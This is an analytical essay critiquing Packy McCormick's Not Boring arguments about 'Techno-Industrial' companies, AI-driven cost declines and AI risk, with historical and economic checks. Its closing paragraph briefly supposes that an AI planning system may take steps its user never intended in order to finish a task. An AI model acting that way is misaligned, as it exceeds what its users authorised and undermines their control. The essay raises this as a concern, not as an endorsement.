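# Packy McCormick's "The Techno-Industrial Revolution" and the place of AI in it

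## The essay and its argument about industrial companies

Packy McCormick is an American writer and venture investor who publishes Not Boring, a newsletter about technology companies and their strategies. In one of its essays, *The Techno-Industrial Revolution*, he argues that new companies will use technology to make physical goods far more cheaply than established manufacturers can, and will therefore win large parts of old industries. He expects artificial intelligence to help make this possible, along with cheaper energy, robots, biotechnology and new materials. But most of the essay is about the business questions of what a product costs to make, who can make it for less, and who keeps the savings.

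McCormick has a financial stake in his argument, and his essays on the subject are an investment case as well as an analysis. He also runs a venture fund, Not Boring Capital, and Lawfare's *Scaling Laws in Defense of Optimism with Packy McCormick* introduces him as the founder of both the newsletter and the fund. Near the end of the essay he asks readers to send him more companies of the kind he describes, "both to analyze and potentially to invest in." He is open about the overlap. In explaining the newsletter's purpose, he bets that the "most biased narrator", the person whose livelihood depends on an idea, is also the most reliable one. He has a point, since an investor who is wrong about an industry loses money, but a fund also has to raise money from other people. In a May 2024 follow-up, Not Boring's *Better Tools, Bigger Companies*, he reports that potential backers of his third fund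 disliked his investing in crypto and "deep tech", and that he wrote the piece partly to explain himself.

The essay dates from around January 2024, most likely Tuesday, January 9. It opens with an advertisement for the investment platform Alto that mentions the start of the new year. Not Boring ran the same advertisement in its Friday issue of January 12, 2024, while the Friday issues before and after it, *Weekly Dose of Optimism #75* (2024) and *Weekly Dose of Optimism #77* (2024), had other sponsors. The subscriber count McCormick gives, 218,868, is also consistent with that date. It falls between the 215,222 in *Tech is Going to Get Much Bigger*, the November 2023 essay on which this one builds, and the 226,130 in the May follow-up.

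### What makes a company Techno-Industrial

McCormick calls these companies Techno-Industrials. By his definition, they use technology to build "atoms-based products with structurally superior unit economics", and they aim either to win on cost in a large existing market or to open up a new one where customers would buy at a lower price. Unit economics are the revenue and cost of one unit sold. Gross margin, which he uses as the main measure of success, is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making the product. A manufacturer that sells a chair for $100 and spends $88 making it has a gross margin of 12 percent. "Structurally" means that something in the way the company makes or delivers the product gives it a cost advantage that others cannot easily replicate, so a cheap lease or a lucky purchase of raw material would not count.

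The definition rests on an idea McCormick calls cost physics, which is what a product should cost given only the materials, energy and processing it requires. His clearest example is stone. To make concrete, producers heat limestone and other materials to around 1,400–1,500°C to get cement, then mix the cement with water, sand and gravel. Stone only needs to be taken out of the ground, yet finished stone is a luxury material because labor makes up 70 to 80 percent of its cost. According to cost physics, stone should be cheaper than concrete, and a company that automated the carving could bring its price closer to that level. The idea is less exact than its name suggests, because McCormick does not calculate the physical minimum for any product, and somebody still has to judge which steps are necessary and which are just industry habit.

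McCormick argues that new technology brings a company's production cost below what its established rivals can reach. The company can then cut its price and take their customers, or hold its price and keep a wider margin. If the cost gap is large enough, it can do some of both. It does not have to create demand, because the markets already exist. McCormick puts chemicals at $4 trillion and building materials at $1.5 trillion. Wider margins on revenue of that size make the company more valuable than the one it displaces.

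McCormick expects some incumbents to do well by buying new technology, but he argues that a separate group of newcomers will beat incumbents in direct competition. His examples are Anduril in defense, Solugen in chemicals and Monumental Labs in stone carving. He grants that most of the promise of such companies still lies "in spreadsheets and techno-economic analyses." Even so, he ends by predicting that in a decade or two there will be dozens of trillion-dollar companies, many of them Techno-Industrials. Not Boring's May follow-up contains a prediction that dozens of companies will reach $100 billion, a threshold ten times lower, though both predictions can be true.

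### ALCOA and Carnegie Steel

Because the modern examples are young companies, McCormick bases much of his argument on two old ones. He uses ALCOA, the Aluminum Company of America, as an example of an inventor, which wins with its own process, and Carnegie Steel as an example of an integrator, which combines technology from elsewhere with control over its whole supply chain.

Aluminum is abundant in the earth's crust but hard to separate from oxygen, and before 1886 producers could do it only through an expensive reaction with metallic sodium. In February 1886, Charles Martin Hall, working in a woodshed in Ohio, dissolved aluminum oxide in molten cryolite, a fluoride mineral, and ran an electric current through it until small globules of metal formed. Paul Héroult discovered the same method in France at almost the same time. The American Chemical Society's *Production of Aluminum* reports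 that Hall had to prove he had discovered it before the date of Héroult's French patent to secure his rights in the United States. In 1888 a group of Pittsburgh industrialists financed the company that later became ALCOA.

McCormick writes that aluminum sold for $17 a pound in 1880 and $0.20 by 1930. Plunkert's *Aluminum* instead gives $17 as the price in 1850, $9 in 1872, and $8 in 1887, before Hall's company had sold anything. But the National Park Service gives $1.10 an ounce for 1884, or about $16 to $18 a pound, so McCormick's figure is plausible as a retail price for small lots. For 1930, Plunkert gives $0.238. The price had dipped below $0.20 in 1914 and 1922, and it returned to $0.20 in 1935. These differences don't hurt the argument much, because the price fell 97 percent from $8 to $0.238 and 99 percent by McCormick's figures. The earliest part of the decline is the most telling.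 According to the American Chemical Society, the price fell from $4.86 in 1888 to $0.78 in 1893, so Hall's company cut its price by more than four-fifths even though it held a patent.

Andrew Carnegie adopted an existing steelmaking process. In 1872 he saw Bessemer converters at work in England. These vessels turn molten iron into steel in minutes by blowing air through it to burn off the impurities. He brought the method to his new works near Pittsburgh in 1875. McCormick reports that Carnegie's first ton of steel cost about $56 to make and that by 1900 the cost was $11.50, which he calls a 72 percent decline. The dollar figures are right, but the decline is 79 percent, the figure the historian Sean Adams gives in *Steel*.

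According to Adams, a Bessemer converter was running in Troy, New York, by 1864, and Carnegie's competitors at Cambria and Bethlehem also adopted the process, so the technology alone cannot explain his cost advantage. Adams mainly credits "hard driving", Carnegie's policy of working men and machines to their limit. Carnegie ran furnaces until the linings gave out and then replaced them. He had a rail mill ripped out after three months because a manager knew of a better design, and he scrapped the Bessemer equipment once the open-hearth furnace proved more efficient. His managers also broke the power of skilled workers on the shop floor, and a high tariff kept foreign steel expensive throughout. McCormick credits Carnegie's integration and his "maniacal focus on cost" but leaves out the tariff and the labor conflict. With those included, Carnegie Steel's advantage seems to have come mainly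 from running a shared process better, and more harshly, than its rivals did.

McCormick's own preference has moved toward Carnegie's side. In the follow-up, he distinguishes Techno-Industrials, which start from a problem in an industry and assemble whatever tools will solve it, from what he calls Toolmakers, whose main business is new science and technology. He writes that he tries to avoid investing in Toolmakers because he is not technical enough to tell which approach is better. A later essay, *Vertical Integrators*, develops the integrator idea further. But a company that assembles tools made by others faces competitors who can buy the same tools.

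### Aggregators and Breather

McCormick anticipates the complaint that investors have heard this before. In the 2010s, a string of startups promised that technology would bring better margins to businesses in the physical world. He names WeWork, the scooter company Bird and his former company, Breather, which rented out workspace for short periods, and says they failed to live up to the promise. The technology they used did not change what their product cost to provide. He compares the result to squeezing a balloon, with the money moving from one end to the other.

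He applies the same judgment even to the winners of that decade. DoorDash, Airbnb and Uber were worth $42 billion, $89 billion and $134 billion when he wrote. They are Aggregators, the business analyst Ben Thompson's term for companies that control access to customers and draw on suppliers they often do not pay for. Airbnb, for instance, owns no houses. McCormick argues that such companies capture profit that used to go to others in the industry, and that meals, travel and rides did not get cheaper.

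He offers no price data for that last claim, and it is probably too strong. When a guest stays in a house that would otherwise be empty, nobody has to build a hotel room for them, which saves materials and labor even if the guest pays the same. McCormick partly concedes this when he acknowledges the value of putting idle resources to use. Still, the distinction helps sort companies by whether their advantage comes from their relationship with customers, as an Aggregator's does, or from lower production costs, as a Techno-Industrial's must.

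### The obstacles he concedes

McCormick acknowledges that this will be hard. A software company can release an early version, watch what users do and change course within a week, but a manufacturer has to settle its plans early, ask for permission and spend heavily before it sells anything. A process that works in the laboratory may not work at scale, and a company that can make one item when cost doesn't matter may not be able to make thousands at the cost in its business plan. The incumbents are very good at manufacturing and have decades of relationships with suppliers and customers. Many of these contests will therefore depend on whether the incumbent can acquire the technology before the newcomer acquires scale and distribution.

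Law and politics can hurt a startup as well as help it. A patent helps only a company that can afford to defend it, and McCormick expects some large firms to infringe and let the startup run out of money in court. He expects Chinese manufacturers to disregard patents and flood markets with cheaper copies, so he advises startups to look for markets where those manufacturers cannot serve Western customers. Established firms also lobby for rules that suit them. Startups can also fail by starting too early, and McCormick writes of a "graveyard" of companies that had the right idea before the economics worked.

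Of these obstacles, McCormick later says the most about capital. Factories need loans and project finance as well as venture money, and in his follow-up in Not Boring he tells readers to run from any industrial company that plans to rely on venture capital alone. He also cites an analysis by the investor Leo Polovets of companies that sold or went public for more than $250 million. Polovets found that the deep-tech companies, like other technology companies, had raised about 11 to 15 percent of their eventual sale price. His sample excludes companies that spent a fortune on a plant that never worked, which are the ones an investor worries about.

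### Whether the margins would last

A reader raised the most serious objection in a comment under the essay. A company can earn high margins, the reader wrote, while its process is cheaper than its competitors'. Once others adopt the same process or a similar one, competition will push the price down toward the new cost. Customers will get cheap chemicals and buildings, and the companies will be worth much less than McCormick implies.

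As an invented example, suppose an incumbent makes a product for 88 and sells it for 100, and a newcomer finds a way to make it for 55.

| Market price | Newcomer's gross margin (cost 55) | Incumbent's gross margin (cost 88) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 45% | 12% |
| 80 | 31% | –10% |
| 60 | 8% | –47% |

At a price of 100 the newcomer earns a margin of 45 percent. It can cut the price to 80, at which the incumbent loses money on every unit, and still keep 31 percent. This is the situation McCormick describes. If a second company also reaches a cost of 55, each has a reason to undercut the other, and at a price of 60 both earn a margin of 8 percent, which is less than the incumbent earned before the new technology. The margin falls because a second company has the technology, which is just as good in the last row as in the first.

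McCormick's answer is partly built into his definition. If rivals can easily copy the process, the advantage was not structural and the company was not a Techno-Industrial. This is consistent, but it is still difficult to identify in advance which companies will keep their advantage. He names three things that can protect one: patents, as with ALCOA; integration, as with Carnegie; and scale, since lower prices bring more sales and larger volumes lower the cost again. In the Not Boring follow-up, he adds that companies that overcome the obstacles will face less competition, and that each industry tends to have one very big winner. He takes the last point from Trae Stephens, a co-founder of Anduril, and cites Uber, Coinbase, SpaceX and Meta, each worth far more than its nearest competitors. Of the four, only SpaceX is a manufacturer. Meta leads largely because people join the network their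 friends are on, an advantage a cement company doesn't have. Uber is one of the Aggregators he had set aside in January.

ALCOA's later history is better evidence, and it supports McCormick's argument up to a point. The company's patent rights ran out soon after 1907, but competitors did not erode its dominance for some three decades. By the time the patent rights expired, ALCOA was building scale. Adams, in *Aluminum*, describes its power plant at Niagara Falls, its bauxite mines in Arkansas and its refinery in East St. Louis, and reports that its capital grew from $2.3 million in 1900 to more than $90 million in 1914. A French-backed rival in North Carolina gave up and sold its assets to ALCOA in 1915. Judge Learned Hand, whose 1945 antitrust opinion Smith excerpts in *George David Smith Presentation*, described how ALCOA would "face every newcomer with new capacity already geared into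 a great organization".

Even without a serious rival in aluminum, ALCOA had to price against other metals. Plunkert notes that in the early 1900s producers held the price low to compete with copper in electrical equipment. ALCOA's success also brought an antitrust suit, which McCormick treats as a sign of how thoroughly the company had won. He dates the suit to 1938, the year the trial began, but the U.S. Department of Justice, in *U.S. v. Aluminum Company of America, et al*, records the case as opening in April 1937. He does not discuss what followed. Reynolds Metals, until then a reluctant ALCOA customer, emerged as a would-be competitor in ingot while the case was running, as Time reported in *Aluminum*. After the war, by Adams's account, Reynolds and Kaiser bought up plants at a small fraction of their value. By 1950 ALCOA's share of the market was down to about half. A company that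 completely fulfilled McCormick's forecast could expect similar attention from the government.

McCormick also assumes that the newcomer and the incumbent have the same revenue. He calls this "a safe assumption" because lower prices will probably bring in more sales. But if the price falls from 100 to 80, the number of units sold has to rise by 25 percent to keep revenue the same, and at a price of 60 it has to rise by 67 percent. A single company can achieve that by taking customers from others, but a whole industry can do it only if buyers want much more of the product.

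McCormick does not need to assume that demand will grow as long as the price holds at 80. The incumbent made a gross profit of 1,200 by selling 100 units at 100. The newcomer makes 2,500 by selling the same number at 80, on revenue a fifth lower. At 60 it makes only 500, and would have to sell 240 units to match the incumbent's old profit. The growth in demand that McCormick takes for granted is therefore essential in the case the reader was worried about, where rivals have caught up.

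McCormick's historical examples suggest that demand can grow enormously. American steel output rose from 13,000 tons in 1860 to more than 11 million by the turn of the century, and aluminum output rose from 125 pounds in 1884 to 148,000 tons in 1939. But builders and manufacturers were putting both metals to uses that had barely existed before, in skyscrapers and aircraft, while the markets he wants his companies to enter are large because their products are already widely used. A builder who pays 20 percent less for stone or cement will not necessarily put up 25 percent more buildings, because the material is only part of a building's cost.

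## AI, cheap energy and robots as sources of abundance

*The Techno-Industrial Revolution*, a Not Boring essay, gives AI a small part, mainly in two of its three example companies. Anduril invests early in Lattice, its AI-powered operating system, betting that good software will let it sell more capable hardware for less money. Monumental Labs uses AI to guide robots that carve stone. Its first robot makes busts, sculptures and ornament, and the company hopes to replace the masons' wages it would pay on every block with machines it buys once. Solugen, the third example, relies mostly on engineered enzymes that turn sugar and water into chemicals.

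McCormick makes the fuller case for AI in *Tech is Going to Get Much Bigger*, which Not Boring published two months earlier, on November 8, 2023. He calls the essay half prediction and half thought exercise, and warns that he cannot predict the timing or specifics.

### The three inputs

The framework comes from Isaiah Taylor, the founder of the nuclear company Valar Atomics, whom McCormick interviewed for a podcast about energy. Taylor said that energy, intelligence and dexterity go into every physical good, and that the world was "right on the cusp of getting all three for free." OpenAI would supply the intelligence, and humanoid robots such as Tesla's Optimus would supply the dexterity. Taylor planned to supply the energy himself.

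This list leaves out raw materials and land. Cheap energy and robots would lower the cost of mining ore, but the owner of a scarce deposit could still charge for access to it. McCormick partly recognizes this. He expects real estate to be an exception to the trend because of zoning and regulation, and says that writing the essay made him want to buy land.

McCormick concludes from the three inputs that every market will come to look more like the software market. A software company spends heavily before its first sale and can then serve each additional customer at very little cost. He expects machines to bring this pattern to physical industries by replacing wages with an upfront investment. For example, a human driver works eight or perhaps twelve hours a day and must be paid for each hour, while a robotaxi costs a lot to develop and build but can then run almost without a break. He also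 expects manufacturers to spend more of their revenue on research, as software companies do, citing figures of 5 percent of sales for manufacturing and 17.7 percent for software.

McCormick writes that physical goods will "approach, not match" the cost and speed of software, because moving and shaping matter always takes some energy and time. Costs will therefore level off above zero. Very low costs don't guarantee sellers a wide margin, and he expects most software subscription companies to struggle. He thinks physical companies will be better protected, because customers will find it harder to switch and robots will learn from the whole fleet's experience. Robotaxis, his early example, were still losing money when he wrote.

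### The $45 trillion estimate

McCormick's largest number is the $45 trillion that he says AI and robots will open to technology companies. He takes a figure of roughly $44 trillion for what people around the world earn in a year from an International Labour Organization report. As a check, he multiplies world GDP in 2020, $85.2 trillion, by labor's share of it, 53.8 percent, and gets $45.8 trillion. Technology companies cannot collect this money today because it goes to workers as pay, but McCormick says that what AI and robots earn goes to whoever sells them.

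The multiplication is right, but the resulting $45 trillion is the price of human labor, and McCormick argues that machine labor will be cheaper. If machines do the same work for a tenth of the price, customers will spend $4.5 trillion on it. They would have to buy ten times as much work to spend $45 trillion again.

Whether they would depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly buyers respond to a change in price. At an elasticity of 1, a price cut leaves total spending unchanged. At 0.5, a 90 percent cut raises the amount of work bought about threefold, but spending falls to $14 trillion. At 1.5, the amount rises 32-fold and spending reaches $142 trillion, far more than the world economy produced in 2020. Demand could not stay that responsive for long unless incomes also grew enormously. The economist DeLong points out in *The Vibe-Horsing Coal-&-Steam Revolution of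 the 1700s* that people who keep spending a larger share of their income on one thing as it gets cheaper would eventually spend all of it on that thing.

OpenAI had just cut some prices by a factor of two to three, and McCormick takes this as a sign that demand will rise in response. He assumes that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, expected the growth in demand to outweigh the cuts. The 2026 market offers a better test. AI companies charge by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes. Phillips (2026), in *The AI boom has a new complication*, reported in October that an index of token prices from the data company Silicon Data had fallen 54 percent from its May peak, to below $1 per million. An index from Ramp, which manages corporate spending, was down 48 percent from February. Token use kept rising rapidly, but spending by the businesses in Ramp's data stayed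 flat for two months.

*The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) found that the heaviest users were also economizing. The top 1 percent of spenders in Ramp's data, who account for about 80 percent of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from businesses, cut spending per employee nearly 10 percent in August. In late November, *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reported that growth in AI spending had slowed sharply while use surged. *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (EconoTimes, 2026) has the most useful figures for McCormick's claim, though it does not name its data source. The average price fell 39 percent from October to November. Use had to rise 64 percent to keep spending level, and it rose 79 percent, so spending grew 8 percent.

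These data cover only a few months of a young market, and part of the price decline comes from customers choosing simpler models. Still, they show that usage can soar without revenue rising much. Falling token prices hurt companies that sell AI and help those that buy it, such as Monumental Labs, though McCormick expects both groups to benefit.

### The Jevons paradox and human workers

In *Intelligence Superabundance*, an April 2023 Not Boring essay, McCormick had already explained why he expects demand to grow so much. He suggests treating AI as an addition to the world's supply of intelligence, which has always been short. He then applies the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently raises total consumption of it. The British economist William Stanley Jevons observed in the 19th century that as steam engines did more work per ton of coal, coal consumption rose because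 people found many more uses for the engines.

The effect requires latent demand, meaning people who would use more of something if it were cheaper or easier to get. McCormick grants that not everything has such demand, since making ten times as much soda would not lead people to drink ten times as much. But he thinks legal work does. With ChatGPT's help, he spent about five minutes drafting a complaint against his neighbor for planting trees on his property. He would not have paid a lawyer to draft it, but he bets that many people would file such complaints if they only had to pay the filing fee. The neighbor might then hire a human lawyer to defend himself, so cheap legal AI could even increase the demand for lawyers.

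Readers objected to this example. One, commenting in Not Boring, asked what anyone gains from more lawsuits and predicted that entry-level lawyers, paralegals and clerks would lose out. Another wrote that the law requires a human to do document review even where a machine could do it. McCormick agrees that it would be a waste for people to use AI mainly to sue each other. He also accepts that AI will automate some jobs, but expects more demand for people who can decide what is worth working on.

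The weak step in McCormick's argument is the move from more demand for work to more demand for workers. Steam engines made coal more valuable because they needed it, but they replaced horses, which did the same job. DeLong quotes the journalist Annie Lowrey's figures for American farms, which had 26.5 million horses and mules in 1915 and 700,000 a century later. The economy was using far more power by then, but it came from machines. More demand for work will protect workers only if AI increases the need for them, as steam engines did for coal. DeLong expects this to happen for software engineers and many analysts in the short to medium run, because AI makes them more productive and widens the range of things they can do. Over longer periods, he thinks machines could take over any set of tasks.

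McCormick's November essay makes this problem harder for him, because the $45 trillion he wants technology companies to reach consists of people's wages. If those companies collected $45 trillion a year and human pay stayed the same, total spending on human and mechanical labor would have to double to $90 trillion. The world economy would also have to double if labor's share of it did not change. With less growth, some of the new revenue would come out of wages. McCormick sets job losses aside in that essay, but says he expects a gap between people who adapt quickly and people who don't.

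The evidence on jobs so far fits neither mass replacement nor a general boom. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. This is close to what the reader who worried about paralegals and clerks predicted. It also raises the question of how people become experienced lawyers if firms stop hiring beginners, which McCormick's lawyer example does not address.

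### The factory that triples its output

McCormick also argues that robots can make factories much more profitable even if the robots save nothing on labor. The United States had 10.1 million unfilled jobs when he looked at the subject, 1.5 million of them in manufacturing. A factory that fills its open positions with robots can run around the clock and make more with the same building and equipment. In his example, a factory that triples its revenue multiplies its profit by 25, though he calls the numbers "purely illustrative and probably wrong but directionally correct."

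The following figures are a reconstruction that gives his result, not his own numbers. A factory has revenue of 100. It spends 50 on materials and labor, which rise with output, and 45.8 on rent and machines, which do not, leaving a profit of 4.2. When output triples, revenue rises to 300 and variable cost to 150, but fixed cost stays at 45.8, so profit rises to 104.2, about 25 times as much. The other rows change one assumption at a time.

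| Assumption | Profit before | Profit after tripling output | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost 45.8, same price | 4.2 | 104.2 | 25 |
| Fixed cost 30, same price | 20 | 120 | 6 |
| Fixed cost 45.8, price down 20% | 4.2 | 44.2 | 11 |
| Fixed cost 45.8, price down a third | 4.2 | 4.2 | 1 |

With a fixed cost of 30, the factory's profit rises from 20 to 120. The gain is 100, as before, but profit grows only sixfold. If price and variable cost per unit stay the same, tripling output multiplies profit by 3 plus twice the ratio of fixed cost to starting profit. That multiple reaches 25 only when fixed cost is 11 times the starting profit, so McCormick's result describes a factory that was barely making money to begin with.

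The larger problem is that the price may fall. McCormick says that extra capacity raises profit "as long as it's met with demand," which he thinks likely. If all the factories in an industry install the same robots, they will have to find buyers for three times as much output, and a price cut of one third is enough to wipe out the whole gain. The table also assumes that the robots are free. If they added 40 a year to fixed cost, profit at the old price would rise to 64.2, about 15 times the starting figure. One reader of the essay in Not Boring asked for "some thoughts on the demand side," which would also improve the factory example.

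### Whether the inputs have become cheaper

Three years later, a given level of AI ability has become much cheaper. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) collected prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and calculated what it cost to run AI models on standard tests of science, mathematics and programming. They counted all the tokens each model used, so a model with a low price per token could still be expensive if it used many tokens. Among the models that offered the best performance for their price, the cost of a given score fell by a factor of five to ten each year. Better algorithms accounted for roughly a threefold improvement a year, and better hardware and competition accounted for the rest.

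Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) also estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of AI performance falls by a factor of very roughly five to ten a year. In one of its examples, the cost of scoring about 27 percent on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, fell by a factor of about three in eight months. The article warns that the real decline may be slower, because small models trained to imitate larger ones often do better on tests than on other work.

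Over the same period, however, Gundlach and colleagues found that running the most capable models became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, because the models were larger and did more reasoning. Rapidly falling prices therefore benefit companies that can work with last year's level of capability, but not those that always need the best model. The chips that run the models have also become more expensive to rent. EconoTimes reports that rates for Nvidia's B200 chip rose 10.9 percent in November 2026 alone.

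Unlike AI, electricity has not become cheaper. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's (EIA) *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026) puts the average American price in August 2026 at 14.87 cents per kilowatt-hour, 5.1 percent more than a year earlier. Industrial customers, the group that includes most Techno-Industrials, paid 9.64 cents, an increase of 7.3 percent. EIA's *Table 2.4. Average Price of Electricity to Ultimate Customers* gives an industrial average of 8.04 cents for 2023, the year McCormick wrote, although an annual average is not strictly comparable with a summer month. General inflation explains much of the longer rise. According to Utility Dive (2026), researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that electricity prices were 3 percent higher than in 2019 after adjusting for inflation. Oil prices have risen more. EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) forecasts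 an average of $96 a barrel for 2026, up from $69 in 2025, with conflict limiting exports from the Middle East.

Solar power and batteries, which underlie McCormick's hopes for cheap energy, have become cheaper. The International Renewable Energy Agency (2025), in *Renewable Power Generation Costs in 2024*, put the average cost of electricity from new large solar plants at 4.3 cents per kilowatt-hour, about 90 percent less than in 2010. BloombergNEF's battery price survey of December 2025 found an average of $108 per kilowatt-hour for lithium-ion packs, 8 percent less than the year before. Developers are responding, and EIA's *The share of solar generation with co-located battery storage is increasing* (2026) reports that they are pairing more of their new solar plants with batteries. But solar supplies only about 8 percent of American electricity, and customers also have to pay for gas plants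 and power lines. A factory that installs its own solar panels and batteries may get closer to the cheap energy McCormick describes than one that buys from the grid.

The record on robots is mixed. The Chinese company Unitree introduced its G1 humanoid at $16,000 in 2024 and the lighter R1 at $5,900 in 2025. Walking robots have become cheap, but they cannot necessarily do a factory worker's job. *World Robotics 2025* (International Federation of Robotics, 2025) reports that 542,000 industrial robots were installed in 2024, more than twice as many as ten years earlier. China installed over half of them. The United States, where McCormick expects most of his companies to build, installed about 34,000, 9 percent fewer than the previous year.

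### Bottlenecks and economic growth

When one input gets cheaper much faster than the others, the others will limit what companies can make. Scientists already report something similar. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, who reported that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues concluded that the bottleneck was moving to later stages such as testing and checking. A company like Solugen could face the same problem if AI proposed new enzymes faster than its laboratory could test them.

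Economists disagree widely about how much growth to expect, largely because they make different assumptions about these limits. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2024) estimated that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66 percent in total over ten years. He reached this figure by assuming that companies would find it profitable to use AI for about 4.6 percent of tasks, weighted by their economic importance, and multiplying that share by an assumed cost saving of about 14.4 percent per task. His list of tasks that AI could affect dates from 2023, and AI models can do far more now, so 4.6 percent is probably too low.

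Davidson and Hadshar (2025) argue in *The Industrial Explosion* that if AI could do all cognitive work, it could first direct human workers well enough to raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. Robots would then take over the manual work, and factories run by robots could build copies of themselves about once a year. This scenario is much closer to the abundance McCormick has in mind, but it depends on robots that can do almost any physical job and on enough materials and permits to keep building.

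The Techno-Industrial argument does not depend on growth on that scale, because a company with lower costs can take customers from its rivals even in a slow-growing economy. But McCormick's $45 trillion would have to come from either such growth or people's wages.

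## What the argument implies about AI risk and speed

McCormick's Not Boring essay on Techno-Industrials doesn't discuss catastrophic AI risk or propose any AI policy. The closest it comes is a passage about incumbents that use regulation to keep newcomers out. He writes that lobbying comes up in every conversation he has with founders, and that Anduril hired more lobbyists than engineers in its first few months. His views on AI's dangers appear in other essays, and a reader can accept the business argument without accepting them.

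Two points about speed follow from the business argument. If new technology will make chemicals and buildings much cheaper, each year of delay costs buyers a year of savings. And because established firms lobby for rules that suit them, a rule meant to protect the public may mainly protect those firms. Both are reasons to examine any restriction on AI closely, but neither is evidence of how dangerous AI is.

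Suppose a year's delay costs 100 in lost goods and a catastrophe would cost 100,000. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points. If the catastrophe would cost only 1,000, the delay has to lower the chance by more than 10 points. McCormick's essay helps estimate the cost of delay, but not the cost of a catastrophe or how much a delay would lower its chance.

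How much a rule slowing AI would hurt Techno-Industrials also depends on which AI it delays. Solugen relies mostly on enzymes, and a stone-carving robot probably doesn't need the most capable model. The price of a given level of AI ability has been falling fast, so a rule that delayed only the most powerful new models would leave most Techno-Industrials with cheap, adequate tools for some time. A rule that made every factory robot wait for a license would hurt them far more.

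### "Safetyists" and Altman's return

McCormick first comments on AI risk and speed near the end of his November 2023 essay in Not Boring, which includes the estimate that AI and robots could open $45 trillion a year in wages to technology companies. He describes a battle between people who want to regulate AI in ways that would benefit its current leaders and people who want to keep it open. With that much money within reach of a few companies, he writes, "safetyists begin to look like useful idiots in a bigger game." "Safetyists" is a disparaging term for people who think AI's dangers justify restricting or slowing it. A useful idiot sincerely serves a cause without seeing whom it benefits.

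This is a claim about who gains from regulation, and it could be true even if the dangers were real. Sprinkler manufacturers gain from fire codes even though fires are a real danger. Whether AI rules favor the leading companies depends on how legislators write them. A fee that every developer must pay burdens small ones most, while a rule that applies only above a high level of spending burdens the leaders. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2* (2026), complains that critics allege "regulatory capture" when proposals would impose costs on those same leading companies. McCormick's worry is more persuasive over the long run, because a regulator can change a threshold. Mowshowitz reports that an early analysis of the FRONTIER Act, a 2026 bill in Congress, raised that concern.

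On Friday, November 17, nine days after that essay appeared, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. More than 95 percent of the company's 770 employees threatened to quit, and by the following Wednesday he was back with a new board. In Not Boring's *OpenAI & Grand Strategy*, McCormick treats the episode as a lesson in strategy and compares Altman to Octavian, who became the emperor Augustus. He writes that the directors lost partly because they missed "the subtle vibe shift from safetyism to acceleration."

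The employees' threat is good evidence that the board lacked support. It is weaker evidence of what the employees thought about risk, since people can back a chief executive out of loyalty or to protect their jobs. The essay also fits awkwardly with McCormick's previous one, which warned about a handful of companies controlling an enormous market. Here he praises the head of one of those companies for defeating his own board, though he acknowledges that the directors ended up destroying their oversight of the company. He also predicts that technology companies will gain power "on a scale no company has had" and rival stronger nation-states, but he doesn't say who should then hold them in check. A reader of the earlier essay had hoped that these giant companies would be "somewhat benevolent" but doubted it.

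### The oil argument

McCormick explains why he does not fear AI in *The Goldilocks Zone*, published in Not Boring in June 2024. The essay responds to *Situational Awareness*, a paper by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team. Aschenbrenner expected "effective compute", or computing power adjusted for better algorithms and methods, to grow between a thousandfold and a millionfold in three years. He compared the last such leap, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, to going from a preschooler to a smart high schooler. He argued that another could produce artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across all intellectual tasks, by 2027, and superintelligence soon afterward.

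McCormick accepts the growth forecast and likes the method. He cites the writer William Hertling, who in 1996 used the trend in modem speeds to predict that streaming video would become possible in 2005, the year YouTube began. But the method also requires predicting what a given amount of computing power will make possible, and McCormick thinks Aschenbrenner gets that wrong.

McCormick argues that GPT-4 is less like a high schooler than like an imaginary boy named Chad, who lies in bed while his parents play him all of human knowledge through speakers. Chad learns to answer almost any question, and with an exoskeleton he can even do physical work, but he never wants anything. Preschoolers know almost nothing, yet they wake up wanting to play. McCormick concludes that knowledge and agency, the capacity to form and pursue goals, are on different curves, and that AI companies are moving only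 along the knowledge curve. He compares this to solar panels, which can keep getting cheaper without ever starting to produce fusion.

This leads him to compare AI with oil. Oil powered cars and washing machines, but better gasoline never made a car want to go anywhere, and the value came from people who worked out what to do with the fuel. He quotes Daniel Yergin's history of the industry, *The Prize*, on the years from 1949 to 1972, when world oil demand grew more than five and a half times, and expects something similar for machine intelligence. His argument can be set out in four steps:

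1. More computing power gives AI more knowledge but no goals of its own.
2. AI without goals multiplies human effort, and people still decide what to do with it.
3. Competition is turning AI models into a commodity, as it did with gasoline.
4. Governments should promote a useful commodity, and only a godlike AI would justify nationalizing it or locking it down.

McCormick thinks nationalization would be the most dangerous path. It would put what may be the most powerful tool ever made in government hands, and people who expected AI to solve everything might stop developing their own abilities. He calls his view "a gut feeling" and grants that AI with humanlike agency will probably arrive someday by some other route. He ends with a bet that he jokingly calls easy to make, because if superintelligence kills everyone, nobody will be left to tell him he was wrong. That is also why the bet can't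 guide policy, since his reputation would be safe even if everyone died.

### Whether AI stays without goals

AI doesn't need desires to do harm. A chess program has none in the human sense, yet it reliably picks moves that defeat its opponent. Similarly, a system that can plan and act may take steps its user never intended if they help it finish a task. Companies also have a commercial reason to build such systems. Chad's neighbors would pay more if he could complete a week's work without someone waking him for each step, and McCormick predicted in November 2023 that people and businesses would have "armies of agents".

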